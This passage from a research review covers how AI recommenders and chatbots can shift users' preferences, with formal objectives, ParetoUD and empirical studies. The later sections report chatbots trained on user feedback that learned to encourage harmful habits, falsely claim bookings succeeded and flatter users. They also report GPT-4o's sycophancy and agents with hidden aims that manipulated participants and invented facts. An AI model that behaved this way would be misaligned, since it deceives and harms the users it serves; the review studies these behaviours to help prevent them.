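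An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. In the running example, the share preferring the blunt answer fell 18 points, from 60% to 42%. If it would have fallen only to 55% without the chatbot, the chatbot caused 13 of those points.

This definition includes accidental effects. An objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly creates an incentive for influence under this definition if random actions happen to unsettle people. Much earlier work counted only cases where training directly rewards a system for changing the person. The broader definition helps developers who want to know what will happen to users, but a case can fit it without the system having planned the effect.

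### Theorem 1 and long horizons

Bob's example suggests that a system is more likely to influence people if it plans further ahead. Theorem 1 proves this for a class of DR-MDPs with two reward functions, a finite number of states and no randomness. The person can move from the original reward function to the new one only if the system takes a particular action, and can never move back. The theorem compares two long-run averages of reward per step, each judged by the person's reward function at the time:

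$$\bar r(\text{after influence})-\max\,\bar r(\text{without influence})>\epsilon$$

If this holds for some positive ε, every best policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough, because bringing about the change loses a finite amount of reward, while the gain grows with every step. The theorem does not cover Bob's original example, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state, but it would cover a version in which the change was permanent. Bob would then lose 200 points once and gain 90 points per step, so influence would produce a net gain after 200/90 ≈ 2.2 steps.

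The theorem also applies to useful influence. For example, a tutor that gives up some enjoyable lessons now so that a pupil will enjoy mathematics later satisfies the condition. The theorem assumes that future rewards count in full, but many reinforcement learning systems discount them. With a steep enough discount, influence may never increase the total discounted reward. Over an endless horizon, influencing Bob would increase it only if each step's reward counted for more than 55% as much as the previous step's.

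### Why short horizons do not remove the incentive

A developer could respond by making the system consider only the next step. This rules out influence that takes longer to carry out or to increase reward, but it also makes the system ignore later reductions in reward from influence that increases it immediately. In another example, a recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait to a user who is not yet disillusioned, while one that always plans two or more steps ahead shows news.

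No planning horizon is safe in every case. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon (steps) | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better choice only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and extending it to 16 would remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is best for every odd horizon and inaction is best for every even one, though they do not expect such cases in practice.

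It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time according to how long it predicted the viewing session would last. The system planned only one step ahead, but the session's length also depended on later recommendations. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records the sessions and retrains the predictor, the system can gradually approach the policy that a long-horizon learner would find. Carroll and colleagues prove this under idealised conditions, including accurate predictions, and note that real recommenders are more complicated.

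### Eight objectives

Since changing the horizon is not enough, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change.

| Objective | What the system looks for | Reason for choosing it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The highest total, with each step judged by the person's state at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Influence pays if the new state gives higher scores |
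| Final | The highest total, with every step judged by the person's state at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system gains by making the final judge easy to please |
| Initial | The highest total, with every step judged by the person's state at the start | Ignoring later preferences should remove the reason to change them | It can cause lock-in, or a change like Derek's |
| Natural-shift | The highest total, with each step judged by the states the person might have been in under inaction, weighted by their probability | It allows for natural change without rewarding the system for causing it | It gives up on improving the person's natural path, and can still cause influence |
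| Constrained real-time | The highest real-time total among policies that leave the person's natural path unchanged | It rules out all influence | It also rules out beneficial influence, such as teaching or therapy, and may leave only inaction |
| Myopic | The highest score for the current step, judged by the person's current state | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
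| Privileged | The highest total, with every step judged by one state that the developer considers correct | If one state gives the right judgments, the system should use it | Someone has to choose the state, and the system may move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction in every state the person could reach, and that no other such policy improves on for one state without making another worse off | No version of the person is worse off than without the system | One state can veto a policy that all the others favour |

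The final objective is the most permissive towards influence. Under it, a single step is enough to justify influencing Bob, because he would score the action at +100 after being influenced, whereas he would score inaction at +10 if left alone.

The next table shows the system's optimal behavior under each objective in the Bob and Derek examples and in the clickbait example, where the horizon is one or two steps. Bob starts in his natural state.

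| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Do nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News |
| Initial | Do nothing | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Do nothing | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Encourage | Clickbait |
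| Privileged | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

The natural-shift objective fails in Derek's case because he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so the objective still evaluates every step with his original reward function. Only the constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD avoid undesirable influence in all three examples without requiring anyone to choose a correct state of mind. Both lead to inaction in every example, since showing ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait example.

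Carroll and colleagues also match the objectives to existing training methods. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user's current state. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it resembles the initial objective. RLHF resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, because a rater judges the answer after reading all of it, and flattery earlier in the answer may affect that judgment. If each complete answer counts as a step, RLHF resembles the myopic objective.

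These matches are loose because they assume that the system can tell what state of mind a person is in, that everyone changes in the same way, and that training covers all relevant situations. In RLHF, the rater is often not the eventual user, so training directly rewards influence on the rater. Any influence on users depends on whether the same behaviour affects them as it affects raters.

### ParetoUD and the veto

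Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD to permit influence when it is clearly beneficial. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy π has if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here *EU*_θ(π) is the expected total reward under π when every step is scored with state θ's reward function. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher under one state and at least as high under all the others. This avoids comparing the size of gains and losses between states of mind. ParetoUD generalises a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that a nudge should be one the person regards as beneficial both before and after it.

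ParetoUD can recommend action. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers their own career, but all of them agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career but does not choose between them.

Bob's case shows how restrictive the rule can be. Compared with inaction, each showing of conspiracy content is 110 points worse for natural Bob and 200 points better for influenced Bob, so natural Bob's objection blocks it. His objection would still block the content if it were one point worse for him and a million points better for influenced Bob. The veto is also one-sided, because influenced Bob cannot block inaction even though it is 200 points worse for him at each step.

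The set Θ includes every state that the person could reach under some policy, even one that the system never follows. Suppose a health assistant could persuade its user that all medical advice is harmful. The user's persuaded self would belong to Θ and could veto good advice, even if the assistant never tried to persuade them. A more persuasive system may therefore have fewer acceptable actions under ParetoUD, because more possible selves must approve each action.

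Unanimous approval does not guarantee a good result either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues call implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target. The system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, although Charlie's real-time score falls from −1 to −5. This is probably because each version of Charlie applies the same level of anxiety to both outcomes, so the anxiety cancels out and only the extra water affects the comparison.

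### Objections and replies

Whether a system influences someone depends on the baseline it is compared with. A recommender has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as inaction is somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, the baseline could be no chatbot, last year's version or a competitor's product, and the same answer might count as influence relative to one baseline but not another. The baseline may also be bad for the person. If Bob's friends were about to draw him into conspiracy theories, a system that kept him out of them would be influencing him, and the constrained real-time objective would forbid it. Carroll and colleagues reply that the concept is still useful for theory, and that developers should be especially cautious where they cannot define a baseline. This advice is sensible, but it does not give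 developers a way to measure influence in those cases.

**Toy examples.** Most of the examples have only two cognitive states and two actions, and the researchers chose the rewards. They reply that one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail, and that a reward-learning method might plausibly produce these rewards. The logic is correct, but the examples do not show which failures are common. The researchers also acknowledge that the labels "desirable" and "undesirable" are their own moral judgments. Evidence from trained systems has to come from other work, such as *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), which describes chatbots trained on users' approval.

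Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI system is given every reward function and the effect of each action on the person. They outline how one might learn these by grouping people in the same cognitive state, fitting a reward function to each group and recording how people move between states. This method would require a way to observe cognitive states, and it assumes that people in the same state change in the same way. They argue that assuming full information strengthens their conclusion, because even full information would not determine whose judgment the system should use. That argument holds for their claim that no objective is clearly right, but a developer would still need this information to use ParetoUD.

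Each reward function in the model scores actions and their effects on the world, but cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another. Some people would object to being manipulated, even into a state they would later enjoy. The model can represent this objection only indirectly, by giving a low score to the action that causes the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending reward functions to cover such changes.

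If no active policy passes the test of unambiguous desirability, they suggest that developers ask whether to build the system at all. In other cases, they expect that developers will have to balance caution against judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can manage this tolerably, because people often help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

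### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the results for ParetoUD as a reason to reframe the alignment problem. They argue that requiring a policy to be acceptable under every reward function makes alignment trivial unless there is also a way to evaluate preference changes. They propose treating alignment as a control problem in which the system's actions and the interaction's design affect both the world and the person, and the aim is to keep the development of the person's preferences within acceptable limits. In their view, a person's values should stay coherent and grounded in accurate information, and the person should endorse them on reflection. They add that the system should be unable to manipulate the person and should leave them able to act when the future is uncertain.

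Their model divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. This could help with Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food and later ordered fast food. A DR-MDP would represent this as a change from one θ to another. In the layered model, the order may express a short-term want while her commitment to health stays the same. But the model does not determine which layer the assistant should follow, since Alice may have recovered and dropped the commitment for good reason. The acceptable limits also depend on moral judgments, which the proposal makes more explicit but still requires.

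Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences can help form them. They cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate. This is a problem for the DR-MDP, which defines a person's reward function as whatever a reward-learning method produces from them. If the questions change the person's state of mind, the developer has influenced them before the system first acts, and even the inaction baseline describes a person changed by the measurement.

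## Evidence that recommender systems and chatbots shift what users prefer

In formal models, an AI system can earn more reward by changing people's preferences, but these models don't show whether deployed systems do this. Companies record clicks, viewing times and ratings, all of which can change while preferences stay the same. The evidence comes from theory, simulations, company reports and experiments on people, and few of these studies measured preferences directly.

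### A model of people who come to like what they see

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, written *p* and *q*. The directions might stand for film genres. The person's affinity for an item is the inner product *p*·*q*, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the person sees item *q_t*, their preferences become

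$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q_t)\,q_t$$

rescaled to length 1. An item the person likes pulls their preferences towards it, and an item they dislike pushes them away. The number η sets the size of the effect.

If a recommender keeps showing the same item, the tangent of the angle between the two arrows shrinks by a factor of 1+η each time. With η = 0.1 and an initial affinity of 0.5, affinity reaches 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. The recommender can therefore succeed with any item the person likes slightly, without finding the one they like best. If people with somewhat different tastes keep receiving the same item, their tastes become the same, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

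They also asked how a recommender could leave preferences where they started. Always showing the closest available item fails, because the person drifts towards it. Showing a random mixture of items can work if their pulls cancel out. For example, showing two items equally often, each 30 degrees to either side of the person's preferences, would hold those preferences roughly in place. If the items were more than 45 degrees away, any small deviation would grow. This result also assumes that each new item affects the person less than the last.

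In the 30-degree example, affinity would stay at about 0.87, while repeating one item would raise it close to 1. A company that maximises ratings would therefore choose repetition. This result is theoretical, and repetition would instead lower affinity in people who get bored.

### Estimating and penalising shifts before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning how preferences change from a company's logs. The logs contain the lists of items that users saw and the item they picked from each. A neural network reads a user's history and gives a probability for each preference *u* that the user might now have. An assumed choice model converts these into a probability for each possible pick *x* from the next list *s*:

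$$P(x\mid s,\text{history})=\sum_u P(x\mid u,s)\,P(u\mid \text{history})$$

Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to generate a list, sample a pick, add both to the history and repeat. The logs don't show preferences, so the forecast depends on the assumed model of how users choose.

As in the natural-shift objective, the baseline is how people's tastes would have changed without the system. Ideally, it would come from users who could consider all the available content. Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a recommender that shows random items, although a random feed may also influence people.

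The usual training objective uses a user's current preferences to score each item they pick. The penalised version also scores the item by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences they would have had with the random feed. A recommender that shifts users' preferences towards its content raises the first score but lowers the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. "One-step" recommenders optimise only the next pick, and "long-term" ones optimise the total over all picks.

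| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users into a narrow range of preferences. Users liked what it showed them, but those recommendations were worthless when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it lowered the score based on current preferences by about 30%.

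Those recommenders were trained on the users' true behaviour, which a company would not know. When the researchers trained the long-term recommenders on the learned user model instead, the penalty still raised the true sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. But the learned model's estimates were too high. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, when the true sum was 6.33. It ranked the recommenders correctly, so it is more useful for choosing between them than for measuring how far each would shift users' preferences.

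The researchers built the simulation so that some preferences were easier to satisfy than others, which meant the recommender could do better by shifting users toward those preferences. The results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce a shift when there is one. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

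### Engagement is not preference

Comparing what people click on under two recommenders would not measure changes in their preferences. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. For example, someone may want calm music while working but listen for longer when a favourite singer comes on. A system that maximises listening time will play the singer, and the log will suggest a growing interest in that singer even though the person's aims are the same.

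Users can correct this only by refusing tempting content often enough. If the singer holds their attention for ten minutes and calm music holds it for five, they must turn the singer down more than half the time. The log would then understate how much they enjoy the singer. Shirali shows that even a small extra signal, such as a "not interested" button, makes it easier for users to steer the system.

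A field experiment on preferences would need to randomly assign people to different recommenders for several weeks, then offer everyone the same items. If the groups then chose differently, that would show that the recommenders had changed something about the users, but the change could be in their beliefs or habits rather than their preferences.

### Training chatbots on users' reactions

Companies routinely do the first stage when they test new chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's answers would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji). They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction and randomly assigned users to each version. The version with the highest weight received 28% more Love reactions than the version with none, but the increase was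 only from 0.10% to 0.13% of answers.

The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, apparently because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. In some cases, it said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

The experiment shows that training changed the chatbot and that users reacted differently to its new answers. Their preferences may not have changed, since people who had always liked cheerful answers would give more hearts once they received more cheerful answers. To test whether preferences changed, Han and colleagues would have had to show all three groups the same answers afterwards.

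OpenAI had a more serious problem with user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

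Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later added sycophancy tests to the launch process and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when user ratings are good.

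The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode is good evidence that momentary approval can be a poor guide to what a chatbot should do. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, because several things changed at once. It provides almost no evidence about lasting preferences, because the update was live for only a few days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people easier to satisfy, which is the incentive that the formal models describe.

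### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those habits. In another, a booking tool failed but the user could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

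When only 2% of the users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to advise everyone else properly. Clues about character in the users' descriptions let it tell them apart. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Removing conversations that an AI judge considered harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either.

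In most of these settings, only the chatbot changed, because the simulated users' instructions fixed what they would reward. In the exception, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the chatbot persuaded them to try it, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated later answers more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

When a chatbot cannot tell which users want validation, training on their feedback can make it more lenient with everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with simulated users, up to half of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault, using the forum's verdicts as the answers. The original model told 34% of the posters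 judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among posters at fault, the increase averaged 11 points for those who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong and 13 for those who didn't ask. The chatbot could still tell who was at fault as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, it mostly learned to side with the users who sought validation, much like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. The users' wishes were again fixed, so the study didn't measure any change in preferences, but it does show how a minority's ratings can change the answers that everyone sees.

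### Ratings before and after a manipulative conversation

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, discussed them with a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

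A third of the participants talked with a neutral agent, a third with an agent that had hidden instructions to promote one harmful option, and the rest with an agent that had those instructions and a list of manipulation tactics. The table shows average ratings before and after the conversation.

| Scenarios | Agent | Good option | Promoted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 |
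| Financial | Hidden aim | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.11 → 5.82 |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 6.88 → 6.71 | 5.75 → 7.19 |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 7.39 → 7.11 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

The promoted financial option gained 1.50 points with the simpler manipulative agent and 0.21 with the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, manipulation barely lowered ratings of the good option. The groups differed mainly because the neutral agent raised those ratings by about a point.

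Sabour and colleagues also counted how often a participant's top choice moved to a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, this happened in 61.4% of cases with the simpler manipulative agent and 28.3% with the neutral one (the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In the emotional scenarios, it happened in 42.3% and 12.8% of cases, respectively. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the agents changed people's judgments.

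The experiment is much weaker evidence that the agents changed people's preferences. Participants judged options for an imaginary person whose needs and budget the researchers had specified, so their own values were hardly involved. The agent with tactics also invented facts and explained away drawbacks. A participant who wrongly believed a subscription was cheaper could rate it more highly while caring just as much about the budget. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and did not test whether the new ratings lasted.

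In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics and possible motives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than those of people without the interface. The study measured beliefs rather than preferences. It shows that warnings can prevent much of a shift, but it does not show that they can reverse one.

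Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic may not protect users. In simulations, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) found that even a perfectly rational user who suspects a chatbot of sycophancy can spiral into false beliefs. Such users detected very sycophantic chatbots more easily. This result, too, is about beliefs rather than preferences.

### How long the shifts last

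In the longest follow-up, most of the change in attitudes disappeared. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured the attitudes of 2,782 people again five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two measurements are not enough to tell whether the effect faded within days or over several months.

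In another of the paper's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to donate to charity. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision the same people made about four and a half months later. The experiment could have missed small effects, but it measured donations, which are closer to real preferences than attitude ratings are.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgments that were still present after 14 to 16 days, when 47 of the 53 participants returned for a follow-up. Two weeks is long enough to rule out a passing mood, but not to establish that values changed, as the title claims. A person can keep the same values and still judge a case differently because a chatbot has pointed out a consequence they had missed.

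People may also come to prefer talking to chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the choice may reflect only what was fresh in their minds. To look for a more durable change, the researchers worked with OpenAI to design a month-long study that randomly assigned people to daily conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

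*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a similar design. The study assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI, and measured their preference for AI over human advice weekly for three weeks. Even a lasting change in such a study could be benign, because someone who had never confided in a chatbot may simply learn that they find it helpful.

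### How a learner absorbs an induced shift

A learner that follows recent feedback cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose that 40% of users would prefer gentle answers without the chatbot's influence, and that exposure to gentle answers raises this share by up to 30 points, in proportion to how often the chatbot gives them. If the chatbot is gentle 40% of the time, 52% of users will prefer gentle answers the next month. If it keeps matching the latest share, the figure rises to 55.6% the following month and eventually settles at about 57%, so the chatbot has turned a minority preference into a majority one. If the company then gave everyone the majority's choice, the share would rise to 70%.

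At every step, the votes are sincere and the learner predicts them well. Methods that discount old votes work best after a real change of values, but they make this problem worse. The oldest votes are the only ones from before the influence began, so discarding them removes the evidence that the change was induced.

Companies that randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot could test whether the versions change users' preferences by having both groups judge the same pairs of answers after a few weeks. With 1,000 users per group and one judgment per user, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points, so a 13-point effect would be easy to detect. Repeating the test after both groups had spent several months on the same version would show how much of the effect lasted. The company would also have to follow up users who had left, because a difference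 in who stayed could be mistaken for a change in preferences.

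## Arguments about which preference changes a learner should follow

A company that knew exactly how far its chatbot had shifted users' preferences would still have to decide whether the chatbot should follow the shift. Researchers and philosophers have proposed four main criteria for what a learner should follow: what the person wants now, changes the person endorses on reflection, changes that came about in an acceptable way, or norms for the system's role instead of preferences. Keswani and colleagues found that participants often reversed their moral choices, and ask whether AI should follow the earlier choice, the later one, their average or neither. They say this depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values, a distinction that each of the four criteria makes differently.

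### Present preferences and autonomy

The simplest view is that people run their own lives, so an assistant should not hold them to views they have left behind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, support fast updating with a mathematical model. Social conditions change at a speed *v*, and people adapt their values to them at a rate *w*. Each person's AI assistant has a picture of their values that catches up at a rate λ, and it pulls them towards that picture with strength α. The model's equations imply that the person's values trail social conditions by

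$$\text{lag}=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the lag is nine times what it would be without the assistant. Raising λ to 0.8 reduces the multiple to two. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updating could make the system oscillate in practice.

The result depends on two simplifications in the model. First, people do better when their values fit social conditions, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary. Second, the assistant pulls people only towards their own past values. If it nudged them towards new tastes, fast updating would reinforce the nudge.

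Critics of this criterion object that a present preference may be a passing urge. Carroll and colleagues note that a reward-learning method may infer that someone "prefers" a doughnut they had resolved not to eat. A defender can reply that autonomy includes the freedom to make choices one regrets, and that an assistant rarely knows a person well enough to overrule them. This reply is a better argument for obeying a request than for learning from it, because an assistant can order the doughnut without concluding that the user no longer wants to avoid doughnuts.

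### Endorsement on reflection

Another view is that a change should count only if the person would stand by it after learning the facts and thinking it over. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that infer what people would want if they were better informed or thought harder, and considers this a partial solution. When someone's values change through drift or deliberate choice, the new values are no better informed than the old ones, so more information does not settle which to follow.

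Kanwal and Tran propose a test that limits how dissatisfied people may be with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end. The test doesn't require imagining a better-informed person. The obvious objection is that the system may have produced those final preferences.

Favourable ratings can hide a shift in values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which made no recommendations. With all three models, participants' average value priorities shifted towards a more personal focus, but their favourable ratings of the conversations did not reveal this. The shift was temporary, and the dilemmas were not the participants' own. Endorsement can also result from the choice itself. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial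 preference was weak.

One response is to combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, giving each a weight. This proposal comes from Pettigrew, who also devised the test for nudges that ParetoUD generalises. Suppose someone's past self scores an action at −8, their present self at +6 and their future self at 0. With a weight of 1 on each, the total is −2, which counts against the action, but doubling the weight on the present self makes it +4. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is hard to say what the weights should be, and that dividing a person into successive selves ignores what makes them one person.

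### How the change came about

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by how the values changed, not by what they became. In one example, a person who suspects there is something valuable in jazz listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. In another, a person acquires the same love in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Ammann tentatively suggests that the two cases differ because the first person directed the process and could have stopped it. A third person, whose recommender system keeps suggesting jazz videos, falls somewhere in between.

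However, most people do not direct the changes in their values that matter most to them. Upbringing, friends and illness all change people's values without their consent, and few of us would call every such change illegitimate. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and offers self-direction as a starting point. A criterion that identifies clear manipulation would still be useful, even if it helped little with ordinary drift.

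Kanwal and Tran include a narrower requirement, which they call epistemic integrity. On average, the system must not increase a person's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences. This would rule out false reassurance about a diet but permit relentless advertising as long as every statement was true.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) contains rules for judging whether an AI system has distorted a user's values in a conversation. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the user thinks the AI's view through and feels that the new position authentically represents their values. Confusion about values also does not count as distortion if it has a cause other than the AI, such as therapy or a religious community. These rules are practical, but they again rely partly on endorsement, and Ammann's cult member might also report that a love of jazz felt authentic.

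### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should treat preferences as evidence and aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and does not pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating them. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness rather than simply reporting what they would like for themselves.

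Under the other three criteria, drift caused by new rater instructions is an artifact, since no user wants anything different. Under a role-based criterion, however, the instructions may express a revised standard, and the learner should follow it if the right people approved the revision.

It is hard to say who those people are. Norms are also disputed and change over time, so the same problem arises for them. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, with guidance on serving the company, businesses that build on Claude and end users, and on weighing helpfulness against other values. Outsiders can criticise it, but the company wrote it. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues found that values set by a developer pulled different groups towards a common centre, even when the groups had little influence on one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people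 affected should negotiate the norms, with different norms for different systems. This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it leaves open what they would decide about changing preferences.

### The influence limits in Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in Constructive Alignment. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. These include endorsement, epistemic integrity, and bounded influence, which limits how much the system may change the person's preferences.

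The limit applies to the distance between two paths. One is the path that the person's preferences θ_t are expected to take under the system's policy π, and the other is their expected path under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here *d* is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B_{\text{inf}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

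*B*_inf is a cumulative influence budget, which someone has to choose. It differs from the variation budget in the regret bounds, which limits how far preferences move for any reason. Suppose a user would want fast food on 20% of evenings under the baseline, and an assistant raises this to 30% from the first week onwards. The weekly gap of 10 points stays below a δ_max of 15 but uses up a budget of 100 in ten weeks. An assistant that raised the figure to 40% for two weeks and then let it fall back to 20% would use only 40 points of the budget but would exceed δ_max.

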